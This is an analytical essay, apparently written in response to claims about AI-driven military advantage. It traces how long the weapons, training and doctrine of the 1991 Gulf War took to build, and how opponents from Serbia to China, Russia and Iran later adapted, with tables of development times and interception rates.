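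The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973, combining separate Air Force and Navy projects. The first satellite was launched in 1978. The production satellites were supposed to launch on the Space Shuttle, but the shuttle stopped flying for more than two years after the Challenger accident in 1986, and the first of them didn't reach orbit until 1989. In January 1991 about 16 of the planned 24 satellites were working, and for part of each day receivers in the Gulf could not get a full fix. Receivers were also scarce, and *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* acknowledges that the armed forces still needed more after rushing extra ones into the field. In McMaster's tank at 73 Easting, the loader read the position off a device on a bracket above the gun and called corrections to the driver.

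The Tomahawk is a small pilotless jet with a warhead, and the version used in 1991 navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps. The Navy started the project in 1972 and flew test missiles from 1976, but the conventional land-attack version entered service only in 1986. The Navy first fired it in combat in January 1991.

The Army began designing the M1 tank in 1972, after Congress had cancelled a more expensive predecessor. The first M1s, delivered in 1980, had a thermal sight, and the better-armed M1A1 followed in 1985. The M1 was one of five weapons that General Creighton Abrams, Army chief of staff from 1972 to 1974, declared essential. The others were an infantry fighting vehicle, two helicopters and an air defence missile. Scales explains that every branch of the Army had a favourite project, and that Abrams wanted to end the argument so that Congress would hear one request.

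The table gives approximate dates for each stage. The last column counts from the first funding or formal start.

| Component | Research and design | Testing | Production | Training and use | Time to useful numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | 1965–1967 | 1965–1968, partly in combat | From 1968 | Crews learned in Vietnam, 1968–1972 | 7 years |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | 1974–1978 | 1977–1983 | 1979–1990 | First unit trained 1979–1983 | 9 years to the first unit, 16 to all 59 aircraft |
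| GPS | 1973–1978 | 1978–1985, with trial satellites | Production satellites launched 1989–1994 | Many troops first used it in 1990–1991 | Incomplete after 18 years |
| Tomahawk, conventional land-attack version | 1972–1976 | 1976–1986 | From the early 1980s | Ships and submarines equipped through the 1980s | 14 years to entry into service |
| M1 tank with thermal sight | 1972–1976 | 1976–1981 | From 1980; M1A1 from 1985 | Units converted through the 1980s | About 10 years for the M1, longer for the M1A1 |
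| Army tactical missile (ATACMS) | 1978–1988 | Forerunners to 1982; the missile itself from 1988 | From 1989 | First unit ready in 1990 | 12 years to a small stock |
| JSTARS radar aircraft | Mid-1970s to 1988 | Radar to 1982; aircraft 1988–1996 | From 1993 | Crews learned on test aircraft in the Gulf | Two test aircraft after about 15 years |

The stages overlapped, so the columns do not add up to the total. Research and design rarely took more than about five years for a single weapon. Testing, production and the conversion of units usually took longer.

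### Assault Breaker and JSTARS

Assault Breaker was the most ambitious attempt to build the whole system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, ran it to test whether sensors, computers, missiles and homing weapons could work together.

An aircraft flying well behind friendly lines would use a radar that detects movement to find tank columns. A ground centre would compare the radar picture with other intelligence and order a launch. The missile would first guide itself, while the aircraft tracked it and corrected its course. Over the column it would release a cluster of small homing weapons, each searching for a tank by its heat or with a miniature radar.

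A Pentagon advisory board recommended a demonstration in 1976, and DARPA approved the money in May 1978. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, worried that the system was "fragile" because it linked many parts that nobody had tried in combat. At least two companies competed to build each major part. They tested the parts separately, then together, and in late 1982 fired missiles at tanks on a range in New Mexico. In the last test, five homing weapons hit five tanks.

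Van Atta and colleagues point out that the demonstration was far from a usable weapon. The tanks were stationary, a radar on the ground was used in place of the one in the aircraft, and a rival type of homing weapon hit nothing in the final tests. The demonstration was good evidence that the idea was feasible, but it gave commanders little reason to rely on it in battle.

Assault Breaker never became a single system. Its radar became the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS), carried in a converted Boeing 707, and its missile became the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS). Grumman won the contract to develop JSTARS in September 1985, the aircraft made its first full test flight with the radar in December 1988, and the Air Force planned to have it ready for operations in 1997. In January 1991 the Air Force sent two development aircraft to the Gulf, where they flew 49 sorties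 and tracked Iraqi columns. The Army fired 32 of its new missiles. They carried bomblets for targets such as missile sites and supply dumps because the tank-hunting weapons were not ready. JSTARS also could not correct a missile's course in flight.

The United States therefore fought the Gulf War with only parts of the system that Perry had described. The most difficult part, a single network that could find a moving tank and guide a missile to it, still did not exist 13 years after DARPA approved the money.

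### Soldiers and sergeants

Preparing the people who used this equipment took as long as producing it. The United States ended conscription in 1973, when its army was in poor condition. Many soldiers in Europe used drugs, gangs controlled some barracks, and only four of the 13 active divisions were ready for combat in 1974. The new volunteer army then got worse for several years. Pay barely rose from 1973 to 1980 despite high inflation, and by 1979 a corporal with a small family was below the official poverty line. That year, six of the ten divisions based in the United States were not ready for combat. By 1980 only half of recruits had finished high school, and the Army was dismissing 40% of its soldiers before their first enlistment ended.

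The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980 made the decline public. Congress raised military pay by 25% between 1981 and 1982 and restored grants for college. General Maxwell Thurman, the head of Army recruiting, sent his best soldiers to find recruits in high schools. High unemployment in the early 1980s also helped recruiting. By 1991, more than 98% of applicants had finished high school, and positive drug tests had fallen from 25% in 1979 to less than 1% a decade later. These figures come from an official history by Scales, who presents the period as a story of recovery, but the change is too large for his framing to explain.

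Better recruits could improve the junior ranks within a few years, but experienced sergeants took much longer to develop. An army that can order more tanks when a crisis begins still cannot speed up the years of service that sergeants need. Vietnam had killed or driven out many experienced ones, so the Army created four levels of schooling for sergeants between 1969 and 1972. Fewer than 8% of the first class at its academy for sergeants major, in 1973, had attended college. Among soldiers who enlisted that year and reached the academy about 18 years later, 88% had.

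### Practising for the first battle

The training reforms began after the Navy found that its pilots in Vietnam were shooting down only two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, and that 40% of the losses occurred in a pilot's first three engagements. Of the pilots who survived three, 90% completed their tour. In 1969 the Navy opened a school, known as Top Gun, where pilots could fly those first dangerous missions against instructors who imitated North Vietnamese tactics. By the end of the air war, the Navy's kill ratio had risen sixfold. Other changes in those years may have contributed, but the result persuaded the other services. In 1975 the Air Force started Red Flag, a series of large mock air wars over the Nevada desert.

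The Army had more trouble copying the idea, because it had to keep track of thousands of soldiers and vehicles hidden among hills. In 1973 General Paul Gorman came across a Navy technician who had attached a laser to a pistol for indoor target practice. The Army developed this into lasers and sensors for every weapon from rifles to tank guns, and coded the lasers so that a rifle could "kill" a soldier but not a tank. It used the equipment at the National Training Center in California, where in the early 1980s visiting battalions began fighting mock battles against a resident regiment trained in Soviet tactics.

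About four hours after each battle, the visiting officers watched a vehicle-by-vehicle replay of how the regiment had beaten them. Their subordinates could see who had made the mistakes. Scales quotes General Frederick Brown, a former head of Army training, who believed no other army, including Israel's, had dared to do this. In the late 1980s the Army added computer exercises that put generals and their staffs through a similar ordeal.

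The first visits took place about nine years after Gorman saw the laser pistol. Each battalion stayed for only a few weeks, so the experience took most of another decade to spread through the Army. The skill that Biddle found so important at 73 Easting depended on this repetition as well as on the tanks.

### Doctrine and command

In 1976 the US Army rewrote the main manual setting out its doctrine, or agreed method of fighting. The new version described a defensive battle in Germany, in which units would wait for each Soviet wave and shift forces to meet it. General Donn Starry, who had helped write the manual, then took command of the corps that would have to fight this way. He concluded that the second and third waves would arrive before he could reset his defence.

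The replacement doctrine, AirLand Battle, was published in 1982. Under it, commanders would attack the later waves with aircraft, long-range fire and electronic jamming, then send fast armoured forces through the gaps. The manual also emphasized leadership, initiative and quick decisions much more. Commanders then had few weapons or sensors that could reach so far, so the doctrine created demand for systems such as JSTARS as well as a way to use them.

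The Army depended on Air Force aircraft for most of the deep attacks, and the two services took until 1984 to agree on 31 joint measures. In 1983 the Army also opened a demanding second year of staff college for about 50 officers at a time. Its graduates worked on all the Army's planning staffs in the Gulf War. The final version of the manual came out in 1986, almost ten years after Starry's first objections, and officers then had to learn and practise the method.

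During the Iran rescue attempt, helicopters, transport aircraft and troops from different services worked together badly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publicly called for reform in 1982, and after four years of resistance from the services, Congress changed the command system by passing the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986. The act gave regional commanders clear authority over forces from all services in their area. Norman Schwarzkopf used that authority in the Gulf.

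### Moving the force

The finished force still had to be moved to the Gulf. The paratroopers who arrived first had only light tanks, and for weeks they could have done little against an Iraqi armoured attack. The heavy divisions went mostly by sea, and once they landed, the Army had too few trucks able to carry tanks across the desert. Parts of VII Corps were still arriving from Germany when the bombing began in January.

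Moving the force to the Gulf took longer than the war, and even that pace depended on advantages the Pentagon did not expect to have again. At the same pace, a country with a six-month AI lead would have used nearly all of it moving its forces.

### Technical delays and political ones

Much of the delay had little to do with engineering. The Pentagon's advisory board recommended the Assault Breaker demonstration in 1976, but DARPA approved the money only in 1978, partly because a new administration had to settle in. Congress then withheld funds for a year because it distrusted the management plan, and DARPA began with money from elsewhere in its budget. After the successful test in late 1982, the services, the Pentagon and Congress argued for almost three years over requirements and which aircraft should carry the radar before the JSTARS contract was awarded.

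The Army and the Air Force had reasons to resist Assault Breaker, according to interviews and congressional testimony collected by Van Atta and colleagues. Long-range missiles raised the question of whether the Army needed so many M1 tanks or the Air Force so many F-16 fighters. The Army would also have depended on the Air Force to find its targets. War on the Rocks, however, maintains that Assault Breaker threatened neither service's existing programmes. In 1984 the two services abandoned the plan for a common missile and proceeded separately.

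Drone development had a simpler version of the same problem. The Army kept adding requirements to its Aquila reconnaissance drone until the cost had risen almost tenfold, then abandoned it in 1987. The Navy had meanwhile bought an Israeli drone, the Pioneer, which flew nearly 300 missions in the Gulf.

Other delays were technical. The miniature radars meant to guide Assault Breaker's homing weapons failed their drop tests, and DARPA abandoned them in 1980. Armies still lacked reliable tank-hunting weapons of this kind long after the Gulf War. JSTARS also had faults that money and support could not fix quickly. After the aircraft succeeded in 1991, Congress wanted to buy it sooner, but the Air Force refused because combat had exposed so much that needed work. When JSTARS flew over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996, it broke down too often and struggled to reach its normal altitude. With a heavy load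 of fuel, it needed about 11,000 feet of runway, while the NATO standard was 8,000.

JSTARS took 15 years to get from the 1976 recommendation to the Gulf War, and about five of those years were spent waiting for approval and on disputes between institutions. Without those delays, it would still have taken about ten years, and the aircraft would still have been a prototype. Peacetime routine also slowed the remaining work, since engineers tested at a normal pace and the money came one year at a time, so a country at war might have cut the 15 years by more than a third.

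Most of the delay in building the volunteer army was political. If Congress had raised pay in 1975 instead of 1981, the recovery could have begun six years earlier, but the Army would still have needed years to train the recruits and promote the best of them.

### A bomb built in weeks

The GBU-28, a bomb designed to destroy deep bunkers, can be cited as evidence that peacetime habits explain nearly all of the time it took to build the 1991 force. Kopp (2005), in *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster*, calls the bomb's development "without doubt the shortest" of any production weapon in modern military history. The Air Force approved the design in mid-February 1991 and dropped the bomb on Iraq on February 27.

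The work had started in October 1990, when Air Force planners, knowing that some Iraqi bunkers might withstand their best penetrating bomb, began to compare 11 alternatives. None would be ready by the January 15 deadline. When bunkers survived direct hits, engineers looked for a solution that needed as few new parts as possible. A former Army officer at Lockheed remembered that the Army had a stock of old howitzer barrels, made of steel very similar to the existing bomb's.

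On January 25 the Air Force asked the Army for some of the barrels. Machinists at an arsenal in New York State worked around the clock to bore them out and attach nose cones taken from the production line of the existing bomb. The first casings reached the Air Force on February 16, one of them with its paint still wet. Technicians poured in the explosive by hand, from buckets. Texas Instruments adapted the software of a laser guidance kit already in service after a week of wind-tunnel tests. Such tests would normally have taken up to two years.

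The Air Force made one test drop, on February 24, instead of the usual 30 or so. The bomb buried itself more than 100 feet deep, and nobody dug it out. Three days later, two F-111 bombers each carried one of the bombs to a bunker complex near Baghdad. The first bomb missed and the second hit.

AFRL gives the development time as 28 days, while Kopp counts two weeks from the final approval. Development took more than four months if counted from the first planning in October. It was fast by all three measures, which shows that urgency can remove much of the paperwork and testing when engineers know exactly what they want and commanders will accept a high risk of failure.

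But the Air Force already had the steel, the nose cones, the guidance kit, the aircraft with their laser pointers, and crews who had dropped similar bombs throughout the war. The test range even had suitable concrete targets and digging equipment, left over from the F-117 programme. The Air Force only had to combine these things, and it produced two bombs for use in combat. It spent the following months completing the tests, and Texas Instruments wrote proper software for the guidance kit. Kopp mentions an argument that the loss of the bunker hastened the ceasefire, but President Bush called the halt after the Iraqi army had already collapsed.

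The F-117 better shows how much urgency can speed up the development of a new kind of weapon. Perry gave it money, secrecy and his personal attention, and Brown wanted technology, rather than funding, to set the pace. The program avoided most of the disputes that delayed JSTARS. Even so, the first unit took five years to become ready after the 1978 decision to build the aircraft, and the Air Force took another seven to receive all 59.

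## How opponents adapted after 1991

The US Air Force lost none of its F-117 stealth aircraft over Iraq in 1991. In March 1999, a few nights into NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian missile crew shot one down. NATO still won that war, and the United States kept a large conventional advantage over most other countries. How long the 1991 advantage lasted depended on the opponent. Serbia countered part of it after eight years with mostly old Soviet-designed equipment, while China needed two to three decades of heavy spending to offset it near its own coast.

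### Hiding from aircraft in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, stop driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. Because the allies sent no ground troops into the fighting, Serbian units didn't have to mass against an attacking army and could scatter among woods and villages. Cloud covered at least half the sky for 72% of the campaign, and pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid guns and short-range missiles. Targets had often moved by the time a controller cleared an attack.

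The Serbs also made targets harder to identify. A NATO pilot, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalled that they drove from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack. He also recalled seeing more and more decoys as the war went on.

Serbian air defences survived by limiting their radar transmissions. A missile battery's radar has to transmit to guide a missile, and American aircraft carried HARM, a weapon that homes in on such transmissions. In 1991 the coalition used HARMs against Iraq's radar-guided missiles to open a safe zone above 10,000 feet, according to Benjamin Lambeth, an analyst at the research institute RAND. Serbian crews dispersed their batteries before the first strikes, kept moving and switched on their radars only selectively. Commanders had also delegated the decision to fire to individual battalions, according to Air Force Materiel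 Command, so scattered crews could fire whenever they had a chance.

This caution made the missiles less effective, because a crew that keeps its radar off rarely hits anything. Serbian missiles brought down only two aircraft in the whole campaign, and NATO rescued both pilots. But as RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) explains, NATO never fully neutralised the air defences and had to rely on jamming and towed decoys to protect its aircraft. The jamming aircraft were too slow to keep up with the bombers they escorted. According to Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, though, when they jammed the Serbs' long-range radars, missile crews sometimes had to switch on their own, which exposed them to attack.

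### The dispute over destroyed tanks

As the bombing ended, American officials announced that it had crippled the Serbian army in Kosovo. Defense Secretary William Cohen said it had destroyed more than a third of the armoured vehicles and more than half of the artillery. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, then ordered a closer study, and his team reported somewhat lower figures in September. In May 2000, *Newsweek* published even lower figures and accused the Air Force of suppressing them.

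| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Reported strikes; the briefing slide did not separate destroyed vehicles from damaged ones |
| NATO command, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Pilot reports checked against other evidence |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Data from a NATO team that searched the sites for wrecks |
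| Yugoslav declarations, 1999 and 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 | Fall in the whole country's declared holdings |

The first three rows include self-propelled guns in the tank column.

Clark's team examined almost 2,000 pilot reports and accepted a hit if at least two kinds of evidence supported it, such as the pilot's account, cockpit video, before-and-after images, or a ground inspection. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this was a stricter test than the Pentagon had used in 1991. But investigators who visited 429 of the sites found only 26 wrecks in the tank category.

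*Newsweek*'s figures came from a working draft dated August 3, 1999, based on data one group of investigators had collected in July, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. The same magazine's *True Blue* defends the Air Force, arguing that the draft covered only part of the evidence and that nobody had suppressed it.

NATO counted hits while *Newsweek* counted wrecks, so both could have reported their figures honestly. A bomb can damage a tank that its crew later repairs or tows away. NATO officers said the Serbs had done this, but the investigators found no drag marks, and the Serbs had few vehicles that could move a disabled tank. Units leaving Kosovo in June still had large amounts of undamaged equipment. The lower figures are therefore probably closer to the number of vehicles destroyed. The Yugoslav declarations also support the lower figures, but they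 are weaker evidence because the government supplied them itself.

Clark replied that the bombing had kept the army in hiding, and he was probably right. But the Serbs could still expel civilians, because this took small groups of armed men rather than tank formations. They drove out much of Kosovo's population in April with little interference from the air.

Milošević accepted NATO's terms on June 3. Serbia's army had survived by dispersing, but by then the allies had turned to economic targets that could not be dispersed or hidden, including bridges, factories and power stations. In late May they left most of Serbia without electricity for days. Russia had also helped present the terms, and NATO governments were openly discussing an invasion. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* describes the air offensive as crucial to his decision, despite many faults in how NATO ran it.

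### China's response to the Gulf War

China's military leaders began studying the Gulf War within days of the ceasefire in 1991. Three months later Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party leader, admitted that China was far behind in weapons and that some gaps were growing. Changing the strategy took longer, because the party's leaders were divided after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. In January 1993, Jiang announced new military guidelines, which told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to prepare for short regional wars fought with advanced technology. The most likely cause of such a war was Taiwan. Until 1988, the guidelines had focused on repelling a Soviet invasion.

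China began by buying weapons it could not yet make. Russia was short of money and sold China advanced Soviet-designed equipment, as The National Interest's *The 1 Picture (And War) That Haunts China's Military Like No Other* recounts. S-300 air defence missiles began arriving in 1993 and the first of 12 Kilo-class submarines arrived in 1995, but the last did not arrive until 2006.

Two confrontations with the United States made the work more urgent. In 1995 and 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate its voters, and the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area. China had no good way to threaten the carriers. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”* traces China's own carrier programme and its "carrier killer" missiles partly to this episode. But the crisis can't have been the only cause. According to the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, in a *CLM Insights*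 interview, China had settled on heavy investment in conventional missiles by January 1996, two months before the main carrier deployment.

The second confrontation came during the Kosovo campaign, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999. The United States called the bombing a mistake. Jiang told the PLA to find new ways to pressure the United States, and officers formed study groups on the Kosovo war. Cunningham explains that China had two familiar options. Threatening to use nuclear weapons first would not have been believable against a country that could retaliate, and building conventional forces that could defeat the United States would have taken decades. China instead chose cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles, which would be quicker to develop and could do serious damage without using nuclear weapons.

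These weapons still took years to build, though less time than a whole new army and navy would have taken. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2007, eight years after the embassy bombing. The DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier, reached initial service in about 2010, about 14 years after the missile plan and the Taiwan crisis. The longer-range DF-26 followed in about 2016. By comparison, China's first carrier of its own design did not begin sea trials until 2024.

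Missiles, submarines and air defences suited China because they could keep American forces at a distance. In 1991 the coalition unloaded its army at Saudi ports for months without interference. A Chinese force that can hit airfields, ports and ships far out in the Pacific might prevent a similar build-up, even if it would lose a battle between equal fleets.

### The balance in 2025

The Department of War's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The upper end of that range includes Guam, which has major American bases. If China could launch enough of these strikes, they might seriously challenge an American intervention. By the end of 2024, China also had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance, which help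 it find ships and aircraft at such distances.

The same report describes serious weaknesses in the PLA, which has not fought for decades, considers itself weaker than the United States, and has lost dozens of generals to corruption investigations. Corruption may explain some faulty equipment, including missile silo lids. The PLA issued no new generation of operational doctrine between 1999 and 2020, and its leaders saw this delay as a major obstacle. China's leaders want to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but they are still unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off American forces, according to the report (Focus Taiwan, 2025).

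Cunningham notes that American analysts now worry about a stalemate over Taiwan, or worse. In a stalemate, China would still lack the clear superiority that the coalition had over Iraq. But the United States could no longer win quickly and with few losses, which is the part of the Gulf War that matters most to the AI argument.

Catching up was slow and expensive for China. Air University's *The Dragon Awakes*, an older American study, estimated Chinese military spending at $30 to $35 billion a year and predicted that at this rate China would not seriously threaten most of its neighbours until well into the first half of the 21st century. Spending then rose, and the announced budget has nearly doubled since 2013 alone. Few other countries could have afforded this, so the American advantage lasted much longer against most of them. Even against China, the United States had roughly 15 to 20 years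 in which it could operate near the Chinese coast at fairly low risk, but it did not use that time to dominate China.

### Iraq after 2003

Lambeth (2010) follows American air power through four major campaigns after the Gulf War: Bosnia in 1995, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. In Iraq, American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. Iraq's army was much weaker than in 1991 after 12 years of sanctions, and the American force was better equipped. Without the events that followed, this record would be strong evidence for a lasting advantage.

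The insurgents who fought the occupation avoided the kind of battle that can be won with precision weapons. They had no tank formations, air defence network or front line. They lived among civilians, attacked in small groups and planted roadside bombs, which became the leading cause of American combat deaths. American forces jammed the radio signals that set off many of the bombs, so the insurgents switched to wires and pressure plates. Vehicles built to survive the blasts did not arrive in large numbers until 2007, four years into the war.

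Precision-guided munitions were still useful. The US Army first fired Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers itself by GPS, in Iraq in 2007. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later listed people planting roadside bombs among the shell's intended targets. But greater accuracy did little to help with first finding those people and telling them apart from everyone else on the road.

About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq between 2003 and the 2011 withdrawal, more than ten times as many as in the 1991 war, counting accidents in both. The insurgents did not defeat the American army in battle, and violence fell sharply after 2007, when the United States sent more troops and won over many Sunni tribes that had been fighting it. But the insurgents made the country far harder to control than it had been to conquer. The 1991 coalition had avoided this problem by stopping after it liberated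 Kuwait.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Many of the guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 were designed to correct a weakness seen in the Gulf War. Cloud and smoke could block the lasers that guided bombs to their targets. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains that the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, grew out of the demand for a weapon that worked in any weather. The JDAM steers by GPS, which works through cloud. But GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and a transmitter near the target can drown them out.

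Russian jamming made several weapons less accurate in Ukraine, including the Excalibur guided artillery shell. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, written between autumn 2023 and April 2024 and obtained by the Washington Post, put Excalibur's hit rate at more than 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, gives a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. Patt credited his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling, a land warfare expert at the British research institute RUSI, and added that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

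The exact rates are uncertain. The Ukrainian assessment relied on what observers could see, and it warned that crews had fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many of these had landed unobserved. Ukrainian officials also had a reason to stress the failures, because they discussed the documents to get help from manufacturers. But Ukrainian crews stopped using Excalibur and the United States stopped sending it, so the loss of accuracy was clearly serious.

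Russia could respond within weeks or months because it had spent years building jammers and already had many. After 1991, China had to develop or buy most of what it needed, which took decades. A leading country's advantage may therefore be very brief if its rival already owns a suitable countermeasure, however long the new weapon took to build.

Manufacturers and crews also adapted. Ukraine first used JDAMs in February 2023, and within weeks jamming made some of them miss by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. The United States delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate fell to a low in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year. Ukrainian forces sometimes used drones to destroy jammers before firing guided rockets. They also asked for old unguided rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and have no signal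 to jam.

When dropped from aircraft, the GBU-39, a small American bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time. Boeing attached the same bomb to a rocket motor so that troops could launch it from the ground, but that version often missed. Ukraine received it in early 2024 and soon stopped using it. Reuters' *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (2024) attributes the misses to jamming, while the Pentagon's head of weapons buying also cited tactical and supply problems, in remarks that experts took to be about this weapon. Engineers strengthened connections inside the weapon and test-fired 19 of them, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*. By March 2025, about a year after its first use, the United States was ready to send it again, according to Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025).

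Jamming affected some weapons less because they had other ways to navigate. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile also compares the ground below with a stored map, as the Tomahawk did in 1991. But Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they expected the weapons still working in 2024 to become ineffective within a year. The United States might have less trouble with jamming in its own wars, since it has a stronger air force and better electronic countermeasures than Ukraine.

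Russia also copied the idea behind the JDAM. It fitted wings and guidance kits to its large stock of old bombs so that aircraft could release them from beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. By early 2025, according to JAPCC's *Countering Russia’s Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*, it was dropping about 3,500 a month, mostly on fixed targets.

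## Iranian missile attacks on Israel from 2024

Alongside the Gulf War, *Situational Awareness* cites an attack in which Iran fired 300 missiles at Israel and 99% were intercepted. The attack took place in April 2024, two months before Aschenbrenner published the essay. Iran attacked Israel again in October 2024, June 2025 and 2026, and both sides changed their methods between attacks.

### How Israel arrived at 99%

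On the night of April 13, 2024, Iran launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*. So more than half of the 300 missiles Aschenbrenner cites were slow drones. Iran was retaliating for an Israeli air strike on its diplomatic mission in Damascus on April 1, which gave Israel almost two weeks to prepare. The drones gave Israel further warning. By Iran International's figures, they had a top speed of 185 km/h and about 1,200 km to fly, so they needed more than six hours to arrive, and Iran announced the attack while they were still on their way. Iran fired the ballistic missiles later that night. A rocket launches these onto a high arc, and they cover the same distance in about 12 minutes.

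Israel also had a great deal of help. Axios' *How Israel's high-tech defenses beat back Iran's drone and missile barrage* (2024) lists American, British, French, Jordanian and Saudi forces alongside Israel's. Rubin (2024) attributes much of the defense's success to the American forces, which reportedly shot down about 70 of the drones and missiles. Iran's main targets were two air bases in the Negev desert, one of which suffered slight damage. Missile fragments seriously injured a seven-year-old girl.

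An Israeli military spokesman announced the 99% figure the next morning. It covers all the weapons together, so a slow drone counts as much as a ballistic missile. According to The Jerusalem Post, no drone or cruise missile reached Israeli territory, so ballistic missiles did all the damage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) counts about nine ballistic missile impacts. On that count, about 97% of all the weapons and 92% of the ballistic missiles did not get through. Even 92% may overstate how well the defence performed, because it includes any missiles that failed in flight.

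### Larger salvos in October 2024

In its second attack, on October 1, 2024, Iran fired roughly 180 to 200 ballistic missiles, without the drones and cruise missiles it had used in April. It coordinated the launches across several bases, so Israeli crews had little warning and no time to reload. It also aimed most of the missiles at a single air base, Nevatim, where 32 got through. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts 44 or 45 impacts across Israel, which is between a fifth and a quarter of the missiles fired and about three times the share in April.

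The damage was still small. Missiles hit a few hangars, and one struck a hardened shelter for an F-35 fighter, but no aircraft was damaged. Shelters and dispersal protected the base after the interceptors failed to. The institute nevertheless concluded that Iran had found a way to defeat the American and Israeli defences by firing more missiles at one place than they could engage at once.

### Striking the launchers in June 2025

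Iran did not get the chance to repeat this on the same scale. Israel bombed Iran's best air defences after both attacks in 2024, and the United States sent Israel two batteries of THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), a land-based system that destroys ballistic missiles late in their flight. On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked first, starting a 12-day war.

Israeli aircraft soon operated freely over Iran. They destroyed mobile launchers on the road and blocked the entrances to the tunnels where Iran kept many of its missiles. Within days they had probably destroyed a third of the launchers, according to an analysis that Reuters (2025) cites. Airwars puts the number of missiles destroyed on the ground at 800 to 1,000, more than Iran fired. No Iranian salvo in this war was as large as the one in October 2024.

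Iran adapted by firing smaller waves in daylight from more locations, aiming at cities far apart and varying the time between attacks. According to Newser's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the Israeli military acknowledged that its interception rate fell from 90–95% at first to about 86% overall.

Counts of Iranian missiles and hits in June 2025 differ, partly because they measure different things. Alma Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* reports 525 ballistic missiles and 50 to 60 hits. Fabian, in *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*, reports 550 missiles, 31 hits in populated areas and 28 people killed. ACLED, which records conflicts worldwide, found at least 36 direct hits outside open ground.

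The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran fired 574 missiles. By its count, THAAD and Israel's Arrow interceptors destroyed 201, and 57 hit populated areas. The remaining 316 failed, landed in open ground or were engaged by other defences. Interception rates normally exclude missiles that the defenders let fall in open ground, so the rate depends heavily on how many of the 316 are excluded. If all of them are, the rate is 78%, well below the official 86%.

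Drones were much easier to stop. Iran launched more than 1,000, and one hit a home.

### Cluster warheads in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and fought for almost six weeks before a ceasefire on April 8. The Israeli military counted about 650 ballistic missiles fired at Israel, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, by Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026), puts the total Iran fired across the region at 2,181, more than three times as many.

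About half of the missiles fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs over a wide area. Israel's Arrow interceptors can destroy a single warhead but not dozens of falling bomblets, so they have to hit the missile before the warhead opens. Iran responded by opening the warheads at high altitude. Each bomblet is far weaker than a normal warhead, and Israel reportedly let some of these missiles through to save interceptors.

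In late March, the Israeli military put its interception rate at 92%, with nine hits by ordinary warheads and 30 by cluster warheads. Leaked Israeli data reported by Al-Quds cover the whole period to April 8 and show 77 missiles getting through, 61 of them with cluster warheads. The two sets of figures are compatible if the defence got worse. Iran fired about 450 missiles at Israel in the first four weeks, according to Armstrong (2026), so roughly 9% got through in those weeks and 19% afterwards. The leaked data give a failure rate of about a quarter for the last week. JINSA's estimates, reported by The Jerusalem Post, put the decline earlier, with the share of missiles hitting populated areas rising from 3% in the first two weeks to about 27% between March 13 and 22. That is hard to reconcile with the official 92%, and the two sources probably treat bomblets differently.

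| Attack | Ballistic missiles fired at Israel | Recorded hits | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 120 | About 9 | About 8% |
| October 2024 | About 180–200 | 44 or 45 | 22–25% |
| June 2025 | 525–574 | 31–60 | 5–11% |
| February–April 2026 | About 650 | 77 | About 12% |

The 2024 hits include missiles that landed on air bases, while some June 2025 counts cover only populated areas, so the improvement in 2025 was probably smaller than it looks.

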